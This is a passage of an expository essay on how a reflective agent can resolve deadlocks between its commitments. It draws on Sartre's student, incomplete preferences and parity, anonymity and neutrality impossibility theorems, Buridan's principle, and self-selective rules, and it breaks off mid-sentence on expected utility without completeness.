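# How a Reflective Agent Can Handle Conflict Between Its Own Values Without Arbitrary Tie-Breaking

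## What a conflict between commitments is, and when settling it is arbitrary

An agent, whether a person or an institution, usually holds several values, goals and rules as its own, here called *commitments*. Each counts for some actions and against others. Often the commitments agree, or one plainly outweighs the rest. Sometimes they favour different options and nothing else the agent holds decides between them. This is a deadlock, and the agent may still have to act. Decision theory (the formal study of rational choice), social choice theory (the study of rules that combine several rankings into one) and the philosophy of action all address how it can act without letting something irrelevant settle the matter. The question matters most for a reflective agent, one that can represent, evaluate and change its own commitments and the rule by which it chooses.

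The standard example comes from the French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre's lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946), which describes a pupil who asked him for advice. The young man's elder brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and his father leaned towards collaboration. His mother lived alone with him, and he was her only consolation. He wanted to avenge his brother. He could either leave for England and join the Free French Forces or stay and help his mother to live.

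Sartre considered several ways the student might have settled the choice. Under Christian doctrine, he should love his neighbour and take the harder road, but it is unclear whether the neighbour is his mother or the patriot, and which road is harder. Kant's rule that one must treat people as ends and not as means counts against both options, since staying at home risks treating the soldiers who fight on his behalf as means, and leaving risks treating his mother as one. The student proposed to follow whichever feeling was stronger. Sartre objected that only the act shows how strong the feeling was, so using the feeling to justify the act is circular. Advice doesn't settle the choice either, because a student who goes to a priest of the resistance already knows roughly what the priest will tell him. Sartre's own reply was "You are free, therefore choose". He concluded that no general morality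 can settle what anyone should do, but one case can't show nearly that much. The case is still a deadlock, because every proposed tie-breaker either left the question open or presupposed an answer to it.

### The conflict in numbers

Two commitments and four options give the case a definite form.

| Option | Score by commitment 1 | Score by commitment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | 11 | 0 |
| A | 10 | 0 |
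| A- | 9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |

A is leaving for England, and B is staying at home. A+ and A- are leaving with a slightly better and a slightly worse chance, respectively, of reaching a fighting unit. Each number measures how well an option does by one commitment on that commitment's own scale, and there is no rate for converting one scale to the other. Adding up the rows gives 10 for both A and B, but this assumes that a point for France equals a point for the mother, and the agent makes no such assumption. It holds only that one option is better than another if it does at least as well by both commitments and better by at least one. It therefore prefers A+ to A, and A to A-.

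X ≽ Y means that the agent considers X at least as good as Y. The agent prefers X to Y when X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. It is indifferent between them when both hold. When neither holds, X and Y are unranked. Completeness, a standard axiom of decision theory, requires at least one of X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X to hold for every pair of options, so an agent with even one unranked pair has incomplete preferences.

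From outside, an unranked pair looks much like a tie, because in either case the agent prefers neither option. The small-improvement test distinguishes them. Suppose the agent were indifferent between A and B. It prefers A+ to A, so A+ ≽ A, and indifference gives A ≽ B. If ≽ is transitive, then A+ ≽ B. If B ≽ A+ also held, then A ≽ B and B ≽ A+ would give A ≽ A+, which contradicts the preference for A+ over A. So an agent that was indifferent between A and B would have to prefer A+ to B. This agent does not, since A+ still scores 0 on the commitment where B scores 10. A and B are therefore unranked, not tied. A- gives the same result, because a tie would make B better than A-, and the agent does not rank those two either.

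Leonard Savage hinted at this test in 1954, R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa, and Ronald de Sousa discussed it in 1974, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. Joseph Raz later applied it to a person who finds neither a legal career nor a career as a clarinettist better, and who does not change her mind when the legal career improves slightly. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, warns against using improvements that had no bearing on the original comparison, because the argument would then compare the options by one standard in one premise and by a different standard in the next. The extra point of A+ counts by commitment 1, which is the standard at issue, so the example avoids that objection.

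Unlike tied options, unranked options also can't be sorted into classes of equals. The agent prefers A+ to A, even though it ranks neither against B.

An agent can judge options on two scales without reaching a deadlock. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes a shopper choosing between 3 apples and 4 oranges, and 1 apple and 7 oranges. Each bundle has more of one fruit. She may still prefer one bundle, or be exactly indifferent, because she has decided how many oranges make up for an apple. Whether the bundles are unranked depends on her preferences between them, not on the fact that apples differ from oranges.

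### Conflicts of value and gaps in knowledge

Sartre's student lacked information as well. He might have waited indefinitely in a Spanish camp on his way to England, or ended up in an office filling in forms, whereas his help to his mother was sure to have its effect. One could take this to be the whole difficulty. Wang answers by supposing that the student can predict exactly how much he would contribute to the fight and how his mother would fare, and finds that the choice stays hard. The numerical example has this feature from the start: the agent knows all the scores. News about the war might move A's first score to 11 or to 9, and a small move of that kind is just what fails to settle the matter. (The example is extreme in one respect. Under its preference rule no gain on the first scale, however large, would put A above B, while a real student would presumably give way at some point.)

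A subtler kind of ignorance concerns the values themselves. Suppose that a correct weight for commitment 1 exists, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and that commitment 2 gets the remainder. At 0.6, A scores 6 and B scores 4. At 0.4, A scores 4, A+ scores 4.4 and B scores 6. An agent that did not know the weight might well decline to rank the three options, just like the agent in the example, even though one of A and B would be better or, at exactly 0.5, the two would tie. This is the ignorance reading of hard cases. On the vagueness reading, which the philosopher John Broome defends, no fact settles where between 0.4 and 0.6 the weight lies, just as no fact settles at how many hairs baldness begins, so it is neither true nor false that A is better than B. Raz and others hold that there need not be any such weight, even an unknown or vague one, and that the options are incomparable.

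Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, proposed another reading, in which options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options *on a par*. Her argument starts from Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect, running from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one. The hopeless sculptor is comparable with Mozart because he is clearly less creative. If a small change in one respect cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, then Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart too. This reasoning resembles the paradox of the heap, in which single grains never make a difference, and Chang devotes the final stage of her argument to showing that it is not a case of that paradox.

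Chang argues against the ignorance reading with an example about drinks. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and finds that neither tastes better to her, even after the tea becomes slightly more fragrant. She is the final authority on what tastes better to her, so it is hard to see what fact she could be missing. Jeff McMahan suggested that her memory of the coffee may have faded by the time she tastes the tea, and Chang replied with the example of two dresses hanging side by side in full view. Leaving independent grounds aside, the argument seems right to me for tastes, since the taster's own judgment is the only standard available. It is weaker for careers and wars, because nobody is the final authority on how much a mother's despair counts against a national cause. For those cases, Chang appeals to how such judgments seem to the people making them. An appointments committee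 that has studied two candidates' writings with care can have positive evidence that neither shows more talent, which is different from having no evidence that one does. A defender of the ignorance reading can still call that impression a mistake, but must then explain why careful people make it so regularly.

The vagueness reading is harder to reject. Broome's main argument for it rests on what he calls the collapsing principle, to which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports many counterexamples. But the small-improvement test does not refute the reading, as the sums above show. Each weight in the range gives a ranking, but no single ranking holds at all of them.

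We can define a deadlock without settling this dispute. The dispute is about value, whereas being unranked is a fact about an agent's preferences, and the agent in the example doesn't rank the options whichever reading is correct. Wlodek Rabinowicz connects value and preference by counting options as on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one to the other. The readings do lead to different advice, because an agent has a reason to keep looking if it suspects ignorance but not if it is sure of parity.

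### Picking and choosing

Buridan's ass, the usual illustration of choice without a deciding reason, stands hungry between two equally nourishing piles of hay and starves if it waits for a reason to prefer one. Al-Ghazali had told a similar story about a hungry man and two identical dates. In "Picking and Choosing" (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing from picking. By the definition that Sunstein quotes in *Picking vs. Choosing*, an agent chooses when differences in its preferences determine what it takes, and picks when its preferences are symmetrical and it takes something anyway. *The Concept of Picking* describes picking as falling back on a causal process unrelated to reasons.

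Picking is common. In his review of *Normal Rationality*, a collection of Ullmann-Margalit's papers, Pettigrew uses her example of a supermarket shelf with rows of near-identical soup cans. A shopper may decide to always take the left-hand can. An observer who inferred that she prefers left-hand cans would be wrong, because she adopted the habit out of indifference.

The ass's position differs from the student's, however, because a handful of extra hay on one pile would give the ass a reason to go there, while a slightly better posting would not settle the student's choice. Philosophers disagree about whether he too may simply pick. *Hard Choices* matches each relation between options with its own response. Between equally good options, a rational agent picks. Between incomparable ones, it can only "plump", which, like picking, is selecting without guidance from reasons, but falls outside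 rational agency. Between options on a par, it may commit itself to one or drift into one. Levi (1986), in a book with the same title as Chang's paper, is more permissive. He denies that an agent always has a single ranking of its values, and argues that it must often act before it has balanced them, so a rational act need only be what he calls admissible, not optimal.

Chang's scheme assumes that different relations call for different responses, but one can doubt that. Much of the assumption's appeal may come from the stakes. Wang points out that picking seems fine for someone who cannot rank a holiday in Lisbon against one in Barcelona but unfitting for Sartre's student, although the two cases have the same structure. If so, part of the discomfort with a coin toss in the student's case comes from how much he stands to lose. Ullmann-Margalit (2007), in *Difficult Choices*, likewise includes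 weighty consequences in her account of a difficult choice, along with clashes of values.

### What "arbitrary" can mean

People who call a resolution arbitrary may be making any of three complaints, and one of these can apply to a procedure when the others don't.

They may mean that no reason supports it. *Hard Choices* uses the word this way, for selection that reasons do not guide. In a deadlock, this complaint applies only to the comparison between the options. The student who leaves for England has an excellent reason to leave, but no reason to leave *rather than* stay. Sartre speaks of choice without reference to any pre-established value, but it would be odd to describe his student as if he had no values to draw on, since his trouble comes from having two that he cares about.

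People who call a settlement arbitrary may mean that the result depends on labels. A rule that always picks the first option listed returns A from "A, B" and B from "B, A", though the options are the same. Similarly, an agent might always side with whichever commitment it happens to call number 1. Social choice theory has exact versions of both worries, called anonymity and neutrality, which apply here if we treat each commitment as a voter. *Conflict and Social Agency* (Levi 1982) traces this analogy between one mind and a group to Plato's comparison of the soul with the state. Anonymity requires that swapping the labels of the commitments never change the result. Neutrality requires that relabelling the options change the result only by the same relabelling. A short proof shows that no rule can satisfy both requirements and also return exactly one option in every case.

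Calling a choice arbitrary may also mean that the agent cannot answer for it. Critics told Sartre that if no prior value decides, it does not matter what one chooses. He replied that such a choice is not caprice, because the person is in a real situation, cannot avoid choosing and bears the whole responsibility. He compared it to painting, where no one can say in advance what picture the artist ought to paint. His reply addresses the complaint that the agent cannot answer for the choice, but not the complaint that the agent has no reason for it. Taking full responsibility for a decision made by coin toss does not make the toss a better reason for that decision.

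A fair coin, in fact, favours no label, and still gives no reason for the side on which it lands. The left-hand soup can is a plain case of label-dependence, yet the shopper can answer for her habit, since it saves her time and costs her nothing. *Hard Choices* supplies a case that fails on answerability alone: the person who drifts into law school because it will please his parents. He has followed a consideration of sorts, and no list order decided for him, but he has not put himself behind the consideration that moved him. (Chang counts drifting as rational all the same.)

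For a resolution rule, the complaints about reasons and labels combine into one definition. A resolution is arbitrary when it is decided by something that neither the agent's commitments nor its evidence supports. The clearest example is the order of a list. Answerability is a further requirement that applies only to an agent that can examine how it decides.

### What reflection adds

Unlike Buridan's ass, a reflective agent can find out which rule it followed, ask whether it accepts that rule, and adopt a different one. Ullmann-Margalit called decisions about how to decide *second-order decisions*, and an agent can have reasons for these even when it has no reason to prefer one option to another. Pettigrew describes her treatment of the presumption of innocence in these terms. When the evidence is evenly balanced, courts acquit. The presumption breaks the tie, as the shopper's habit does,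 but a society has substantive reasons for it, because it would rather acquit the guilty than convict the innocent and because judges who each used their own tie-breaker would treat defendants unjustly.

This does not resolve the student's case so easily. Suppose one rule is "do what commitment 1 favours" and another is "do what commitment 2 favours". Given A and B, the first rule produces scores of (10, 0) and the second produces (0, 10). These are the same scores as for the options themselves, so the agent faces the same deadlock in choosing a rule. But if endless hesitation leaves both commitments with nothing, at (0, 0), then both favour having some rule that ends it, though they favour different rules.

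A reflective agent can also revise its commitments. *Hard Choices* holds that when the reasons given to an agent are on a par, the agent can create a new reason by putting its will behind some feature of one option, such as the financial security of a legal career. Chang calls this "committing", in a narrower sense than the one defined at the start. Wang doubts that present AI agents have the autonomy to settle a hard choice in a comparable way. Even if an agent does have this power, the revision itself may be arbitrary. If nothing the agent held before supported strengthening commitment 1 over commitment 2, the revision has no basis in its earlier commitments, even though its later choice of A follows from the revised ones.

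## Why no rule that treats commitments and options alike can always decide

Anonymity keeps the labels of the commitments from affecting the result, and neutrality does the same for the labels of the options. An agent that wants to avoid arbitrary decisions has reason to demand both. It also has to act, so it needs a *decisive* rule, one that always returns exactly one option. For an agent with two commitments and two options, like Sartre's student, no deterministic rule has all three properties.

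### Two commitments and two options

A rule takes a *profile*, which records how each commitment ranks the options, and returns an option. A rule is deterministic if it always returns the same option for the same profile. In the student's profile, commitment 1 (the fight) ranks A, leaving for England, above B, staying at home, and commitment 2 (his mother) ranks B above A. Suppose an anonymous and neutral rule returns A here.

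1. Swap the two commitments. Commitment 1 now ranks B above A, and commitment 2 ranks A above B. By anonymity, the rule still returns A.
2. Go back to the original profile and swap the options instead, writing B wherever A stood and A wherever B stood. By neutrality, the rule now returns B.
3. Both swaps produce the same profile: commitment 1 ranks B above A, and commitment 2 ranks A above B. The rule would have to return A and also B on it, which a decisive rule cannot do.

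If the rule had returned B at the start, the same steps would work with the letters swapped. The proof assumes nothing about how the rule works internally, so it applies to any procedure that meets the same conditions, however clever.

The case is small enough to check by counting. Each of the two commitments can rank the two options in two ways, which gives four profiles and 2⁴ = 16 deterministic rules. A reasonable rule follows both commitments whenever they agree. This requirement fixes the result on two profiles and leaves four rules.

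| Rule | Result if 1 favours A and 2 favours B | Result if 1 favours B and 2 favours A | Property it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side with commitment 1 | A | B | anonymity |
| Side with commitment 2 | B | A | anonymity |
| A unless both favour B | A | A | neutrality |
| B unless both favour A | B | B | neutrality |

So a decisive agent with two commitments and two options either lets one commitment prevail in every conflict or keeps a default option.

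Anonymity is a reasonable requirement for deadlocked values as well as for voters. Citizens have equal standing, while a mother and a national cause differ in content, so a rule could favour the mother without relying on a label. An agent that puts family before country should act on that difference, but it has no deadlock. In a deadlock, nothing the agent holds makes the difference a reason to side with one commitment, so a rule that relies on it has no more support than a rule that relies on the numbers 1 and 2. The same applies to options. If the student values staying because he could still leave later, then keeping his choices open is a further commitment and belongs in the profile.

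### A third commitment

The best-known result about anonymous and neutral rules appears to contradict the proof. In *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, May (1952) showed that majority decision is the only rule for two options that is decisive, anonymous, neutral and *positively responsive*. Positive responsiveness means that if an option is tied or winning and one voter shifts towards it, that option then wins.

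A rule can be "decisive" in May's sense and still produce a tie. *Kenneth O. May* (Hansen, 2009) sets out May's framework, in which each voter's preference between x and y counts as 1, 0 or −1, and the group's decision is also 1, 0 or −1, with 0 standing for a tie. A rule is decisive if it always gives one of these three values. Majority decision gives the student a 0, which satisfies this condition but doesn't settle where he should go.

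*Mathellaneous* gives the theorem for an odd number of voters with no indifference, which rules out ties. Let *n* be the number of commitments and *k* the number that rank A above B. Anonymity means that only *k* can affect the result. Neutrality means that the rule returns A at *k* exactly when it returns B at *n* − *k*. If *n* is even, *k* can equal *n*/2. The rule would then return A exactly when it returned B, so it could not choose between them, as in the student's case. If *n* is odd, *k* cannot equal *n*/2. If we also require that extra support never hurt an option, the rule must return A whenever *k* exceeds *n*/2.

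An agent with three commitments and two options can therefore decide every case without favouring a label. This helps only if the agent really holds the third commitment. If it adopted that commitment to break the tie, it would have to explain why it didn't adopt one that favours the opposite side.

A third option can undo the gain. Suppose the student could also join a resistance cell in his own town (C), and has a third commitment, to the friends he grew up with there. His commitment to the fight favors A, then C, then B. His commitment to his friends favors C, then B, then A, since they need him in town and preferably in the cell. His commitment to his mother favors B, then A, then C, because a cell in the town exposes her to reprisals. A then beats C, C beats B, and B beats A, each by two to one. This is a *Condorcet cycle*, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who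 studied them.

The cycle rules out every anonymous and neutral decisive rule, not only majority voting. If we rename A as C, C as B and B as A, the fight's ranking becomes the ranking his friends had, theirs becomes his mother's, and hers becomes the fight's. The three rankings are the same as before, but they belong to different commitments. Anonymity therefore requires the rule to choose the same option as before, while neutrality requires it to choose a different one.

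### The general conditions

The economist Hervé Moulin (1983) worked out which numbers of commitments and options allow an anonymous, neutral and decisive rule. *Anonymous, neutral, and resolute social choice revisited* (Ozkes and Sanver, 2020) restates his conditions. Suppose there are *n* commitments and *m* options, at least two of each, and every commitment ranks all the options without ties.

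- An anonymous, neutral and decisive rule exists if and only if *m* is not a sum of divisors of *n* that are greater than 1. The same divisor may appear in the sum more than once.
- If the rule must also be *efficient*, such a rule exists if and only if *n* has no prime divisor less than or equal to *m*. An efficient rule never returns an option when every commitment ranks some other option above it.

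| Commitments (*n*) | Options (*m*) | Anonymous, neutral, decisive | Also efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | impossible | impossible |
| 2 | 3 | possible | impossible |
| 2 | 4 | impossible (4 = 2 + 2) | impossible |
| 3 | 2 | possible | possible |
| 3 | 3 | impossible | impossible |
| 3 | 4 | possible | impossible |
| 5 | 4 | possible | possible |
| 6 | any number | impossible | impossible |

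The proof of the condition with efficiency extends the Condorcet cycle. Suppose some number *d* from 2 to *m* divides *n*, so the commitments can be split into *d* equal groups. The first group ranks *d* of the options in a fixed order, and each later group starts one place further along and wraps round. Every group puts the remaining options at the bottom. Shifting the *d* options by one place has the same effect as shifting the groups, so the rule cannot single out any of these options. Efficiency excludes the remaining options, so the rule cannot choose any option. Setting *d* = 2 gives the student's conflict, and *d* = 3 gives the cycle.

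For the other direction, Ozkes and Sanver use a rule they call iterative plurality. It keeps the options that rank first under the most commitments, discards the others, and repeats until nothing changes. Each survivor then ranks first under the same number of commitments, so the number of survivors divides *n*. If no number from 2 to *m* divides *n*, only one option survives.

If a rule need not be efficient, it can choose without favouring any label exactly when some option stays in place under every relabelling that leaves the profile looking the same. This can fail with two commitments and four options. One commitment may rank W over X over Y over Z, and the other X over W over Z over Y. Exchanging W with X and Y with Z turns each ranking into the other and moves every option, so the rule cannot choose any of them without favouring a label.

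With three options, exchanging two leaves the third in place, but the third may be terrible. Suppose the student has a further option D, being arrested at the border, which both commitments rank last. If we exchange A with B and the two commitments with each other, only D stays where it was, so a rule that is anonymous, neutral and decisive must choose D. *The finer structure of resolute, neutral, and anonymous social choice correspondences* (Campbell and Kelly, 2015) shows that whenever the number of options exceeds the smallest prime that divides the number of voters, every such rule sometimes returns an option that everyone ranks near the bottom. The line in the conditions that drops efficiency is therefore of mathematical interest but little use to an agent, since the rules it admits can do worse by every commitment than a plain default.

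The impossibility says that a symmetric rule fails in some cases, not that it fails in all. Take two commitments and three options, and let commitment 1 rank X over Y over Z. Commitment 2 can rank them in six ways, and only one of the six, Y over X over Z, prevents an efficient symmetric rule from returning a single option. If commitment 2 has the reverse ranking, Z over Y over X, symmetry even supplies an answer, because Y is the one option that stays in place. Y is also the obvious compromise. An agent in a deadlock therefore has some reason to look for further options before it changes its rule. (Iterative plurality misses this one. It looks only at top places and returns a tie between X and Z.)

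Ozkes and Sanver try to preserve decisiveness by weakening neutrality. Their *consequential neutrality* requires only that each option win in the same number of possible profiles. When there are more options than commitments, some anonymous and decisive rule always satisfies it. But this doesn't help the student, who has two commitments and two options. An anonymous rule must choose the same option, say A, in both profiles where his commitments conflict. For B to win equally often, it would have to win in both profiles where the commitments agree, including the one where both rank A higher.

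### When strengths of preference count

The main limit of all these results is that they use only rankings. In the original example, A scored (10, 0) and B scored (0, 10). If B scored (0, 6) instead, the two swaps would change the profile, because the gap of 10 would favor B instead of A. A rule that adds up the scores would then choose A, by 10 to 6, while still treating commitments and options alike.

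But this result depends on the units. If commitment 2 is measured in half-points, B's 6 becomes 12, and the sum favours B. If units can't be compared across commitments, rescaling one commitment's scores should not change the result. Multiplying the second scale by 10/6 restores the scores (10, 0) and (0, 10), so the two-by-two proof applies again. With two options, then, strengths of preference can help only an agent that has a common scale, and finding one is a separate problem.

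A third option makes the separate scales somewhat more useful. Without comparing the scales' units, the agent can say that an intermediate option is 80% of the way from worst to best on commitment 1's scale, but only 50% of the way on commitment 2's. Such fractions often break the symmetry, but they can also mirror each other exactly, in which case the symmetry remains.

### Decisions close to a tie

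Even if the agent has a common scale, so that exact ties are rare, it can still run out of time. In *Buridan's Principle*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (1984) gives the general argument that no mechanism can choose between separate outcomes within a bounded time if its input varies continuously.

In his proof, Buridan's ass stands on a line between bales of hay at positions 0 and 1. Let *A*ₜ(*x*) be its position at time *t* if it started at *x*. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so *A*ₜ(0) = 0 and *A*ₜ(1) = 1. If the ass is a physical system whose later position depends continuously on where it started, then *A*ₜ(*x*) takes every value between 0 and 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1. Some starting point therefore leaves the ass between the bales at time *t*, and by continuity so do all starting points close enough to it. This holds for every *t*, including times by which the ass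 has starved. For an agent with commitments, *x* can be the balance of its evidence between A and B.

A simple model shows how long such a decision takes. Let the margin *x* run from −1 to 1, and let the mechanism amplify it at a constant rate *r*, so that after time *t* it has grown to *xe*^(*rt*). The agent takes A when the margin reaches 1 and B when it reaches −1, which happens at

*t* = (1/*r*) ln(1/|*x*|).

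At a growth rate of one per second, a margin of 0.1 takes 2.3 seconds to produce a decision, and a margin of 0.001 takes 6.9. A margin of exactly 0 never grows. If all starting margins are equally likely, the chance that the agent is still undecided after *t* seconds is *e*^(−*t*), or about 1 in 22,000 after ten seconds. Lamport reports the same exponential decline for well-designed circuits. In a note on *Buridan's Principle*, he recalls a psychologist whose formula for decision times went to infinity where two options were equal. The psychologist fitted the data with a bounded curve anyway.

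People who hear the argument usually suggest a default: if the agent can't decide in time, let it take A. Lamport answers that the agent must then decide whether it can decide, and that decision has a boundary too. An agent that follows its ranking when it has one and uses a fallback in a deadlock has the same problem, since it must first establish whether it is in a deadlock. Random noise does not help either. It makes it hard to starve the ass on purpose, but a random push is as likely to move the ass into the undecided region as out of it.

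The assumption of continuity is open to question. Lamport finds it less clear in quantum physics than in classical physics, though he doubts that quantum effects avoid the problem. In engineering, an *arbiter* is a device that makes a discrete decision from a continuous input. *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter* argues that continuity must be proved for the device in question, because some reasonable models of how discrete and continuous parts interact do permit reliable arbiters. A digital agent that compares two stored whole numbers can also decide reliably in a fixed time. The difficulty then arises earlier, when the agent turns continuous evidence into those numbers.

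In practice the principle is less of a problem than the symmetry proof. Computer designers deal with it by waiting slightly longer, for instance by letting a processor respond to a signal three instructions later instead of at once. Close to a tie, both options are usually acceptable, so choosing the slightly worse one matters little. The danger is in failing to decide in time, as in Lamport's example of a driver at a railway crossing who starts to cross, hesitates and is still on the track when the train arrives. A driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road is better off if he can stop first, because he can then take as long as he likes to choose between left and right. Whether an agent can safely hesitate depends on what happens to it and its commitments in the meantime.

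### Choosing the rule by the agent's own values

A reflective agent can evaluate its rule as well as its options, but once it faces the student's conflict, choosing between siding with commitment 1 and siding with commitment 2 repeats the deadlock. Adding the two default rules from the table doesn't help, because one leads to A and the other to B, and the commitments split over them in the same way. The same split would recur with a rule for choosing rules, and with any rule above it. The series can therefore produce a decision only if at least one of its rules is not both anonymous and neutral, which means that rule treats the commitments or the options unequally.

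James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock raised this regress for political constitutions in 1962, when they asked how a society chooses the rule for choosing its rules. They then considered unanimous consent, under which the question is no longer a problem. The student cannot rely on unanimity, because nothing that would settle his case is acceptable under all his commitments.

A rule might end the regress by selecting itself. *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems* (Koray 2000) makes this idea precise. Voters rank a rule and its rivals by the options each would select, and the rule is *self-selective* if it selects itself when applied to those rankings. It is universally self-selective if it does so against every finite set of rivals. Koray proved that a neutral rule that respects unanimity is universally self-selective if and only if it is dictatorial,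 which for an agent means that the same commitment always prevails.

The student's Condorcet cycle illustrates why. Suppose he settles every choice between two things by a majority of his three commitments. Whatever option his rule returns in the cycle, some other option beats it by two to one, and some rival rule returns that other option. Two of his three commitments therefore favour the rival, so his own rule selects the rival over itself. The rule "always side with the fight" does select itself, because no rival can lead to an option that ranks higher on that commitment. But "always side with his mother" selects itself for the same reason. Self-selection therefore leaves the agent with one candidate rule for each commitment and no way to choose among them.

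Koray's requirement is demanding because a rule must select itself over every rival, however bad. *Self-selective social choice functions* relaxes this requirement with a constitution that excludes inefficient rules from the competition, which allows non-dictatorial rules to select themselves. This does not help with two commitments and two options, because the symmetry proof still applies to any rule the constitution allows.

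Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, set a weaker requirement for a rule. They call a voting rule *self-stable* if a society that uses it to vote on rules would not replace it. In their model, *n* voters face a status quo and a proposed change, which passes if at least *s* of them support it. The quota *s* is the voting rule. When the voters choose the quota, each knows only the probability that he or she will support the change. Each gets 1 if the side he or she prefers wins and 0 if it loses. A quota *s* is self-stable if there is no other quota that at least *s* voters prefer to it.

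Barberà and Jackson show that once voters know which side they are on, a vote about the quota can't alter the outcome. If a proposed change has enough supporters to pass, they can also stop any new quota that would block it. If it has too few, they are also too few to lower the quota. This confirms for societies what the student's case suggested. It also shows that an agent might do better by settling on a rule before it knows which conflicts will arise.

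If an odd number of voters all have the same probability of supporting change, majority rule is the only self-stable quota, even when everyone is very likely to support the status quo. If their probabilities differ, there may be no self-stable quota. Barberà and Jackson give the example of five voters, three with a probability of 1/2, one with 3/8 and one with 3/16, whose favourite quotas are 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4 respectively. At a quota of 4, four voters want to lower it, which is enough to change it. At 3, the three voters who favour 2 have enough votes to lower it. At 2, the other two have enough votes to raise it. At 1 or 5, all five voters want a change.

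A society can avoid such cycling by using a separate, stricter rule for amendments. For example, majority rule is always self-stable if only a unanimous vote can change it. Majority rule gives the highest total of expected wins, so any change that benefits one voter harms another.

For an agent with two commitments, the model allows only two quotas, which are the two default rules from the table. With staying as the status quo, a quota of 2 means "stay unless both favour leaving", and a quota of 1 means "leave unless both favour staying". Suppose that in future conflicts of this kind, commitment 1 has a probability of 0.7 of favouring change and commitment 2 a probability of 0.4. Under a quota of 1, the outcome matches what commitment 1 favours with probability 0.88 and what commitment 2 favours with probability 0.58. A quota of 2 reverses these figures. Commitment 1 therefore favours a quota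 of 1 and commitment 2 a quota of 2, so choosing a rule in advance leads to a deadlock over which rule to use. The quota of 2 is nevertheless self-stable, because replacing it requires the support of both commitments and only commitment 1 favours doing so. This result depends on the special standing of the status quo, which Barberà and Jackson name as a difference from Koray's setting. If leaving were the status quo, a quota of 2 would protect leaving instead. Barberà and Jackson claim only that self-stable rules last, not that they are better.

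Philip Trammell reached a more hopeful conclusion about a related regress in 2021. He considered an agent that is unsure which theory of decision is correct, unsure how to act on that uncertainty, and so on without end. He proved that such an agent can still arrive at a definite value for each option, provided that

- all the theories express value on one common numerical scale;
- the agent takes only finitely many theories seriously, each of which gives a value to every option in every case and responds to small changes in its inputs with small changes in its outputs;
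- the same theories, with the same probabilities, apply at every level;
- whenever the theories disagree about an option, its value lies strictly between the lowest and highest values they give it.

Under these conditions, the theories' valuations move closer together at each level and converge on a single number. If the hierarchy continues beyond the finite levels, convergence no longer requires continuity or the same theories at every level. In Trammell's example, an option is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent gives probability 1/2 to a theory that takes the average and 1/2 to a cautious theory that takes the midpoint between the average and the worst case. At the first level, the theories value the option at 1/2 and 1/4. Applying the same theories to those two values gives 3/8 and 5/16 at the second level, and repeating the process gives 11/32 and 21/64 at the third. Both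 sequences approach 1/3.

This answers the claim that a regress of rules can never guide action. It helps less in a deadlock, because the agent lacks the common scale that the first condition requires. The last condition is also restrictive, since it excludes what Trammell calls stubborn theories, such as one that always adopts the worst value on offer. If an agent gives that theory even 1 per cent credence at every level, and gives averaging the other 99 per cent, the value it assigns to an option with a 99 per cent chance of being worth 1 sinks towards 0. The option then ranks below one that is certain to be worth 0.0001. If the agent also gives credence to a theory that always adopts the best value, the range of values never narrows. "Side with commitment 1 at every level" and "side with commitment 2 at every level" are stubborn in the same way.

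A definite value also doesn't guarantee a decision. In Trammell's example, an alternative worth exactly 1/3 ties with the uncertain option, but no finite number of steps reveals the tie, because one theory stays above 1/3 and the other stays below it. An agent that gave its two commitments equal weight on a common scale would also find A and B equal, and would then need a way to choose between them.

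### What the agent can give up

The two-by-two proof concerns a deterministic rule that returns one option, treats the commitments alike and the options alike, and takes the commitments as they are. An agent facing such a conflict has to give up at least one of these conditions.

- A single answer: the rule returns both A and B, and leaves the agent free to take either.
- Determinism: a fair coin gives A and B equal chances, and those chances stay the same when the labels change places.
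- Equal treatment of the commitments: the agent always sides with the fight, or always with his mother.
- Equal treatment of the options: the agent keeps a default, such as staying at home unless both commitments favour leaving.
- The commitments as they stand: the agent adds a commitment, strengthens one it has, or adopts a common scale, so that the profile is no longer symmetric.

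## Choosing without a ranking

The mildest concession is to stop requiring a single answer and let the rule return both A and B, a set that stays the same when the labels are swapped. The agent must still choose one option from the set, and if there are more than two options, it also needs a test for which ones belong in it.

### Several rankings that must agree

If there are no ties, a single list from best to worst describes complete preferences over a finite number of options. Incomplete preferences need several lists, and the agent prefers X to Y exactly when X stands above Y on every list. Two are enough for the original four options:

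- A+, A, A-, B
- B, A+, A, A-

Both lists put A+ above A and A above A-. One list puts B above all three and the other puts B below all three, so B is unranked against them. The *order dimension* of an agent's preferences is the smallest number of lists that reproduces them. Here it is 2.

Other preferences need more lists. Suppose an agent can help either one or two of its three friends. It prefers helping two of them to helping only one of those two, and it ranks nothing else. Helping friend 1 alone is then unranked against helping friends 2 and 3, so some list must put friend 1 alone above that pair. The same is true of each other friend and the remaining pair. No list can do this for two friends at once. A list that put friend 1 above friends 2 and 3, and friend 2 above friends 1 and 3, would be circular: friend 1, then friends 2 and 3, then friend 2, then friends 1 and 3, then friend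 1 again. The order dimension is therefore 3.

Each list need not correspond to exactly one of the agent's commitments. The student's preferences would stay the same if we added a third list that ranked A+ first, then B, A and A-. Someone who knows only an agent's preferences can work out the fewest lists that would account for them, but not how many commitments the agent has.

### Preferences over lotteries

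Most options have uncertain results, and then a list of outcomes is not enough. Let a lottery *p* give each outcome a probability, and let E*ₚ*(*u*) be the expected value of a utility function *u* under *p*. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the standard axioms, apart from completeness, if and only if there is a set *U* of utility functions such that

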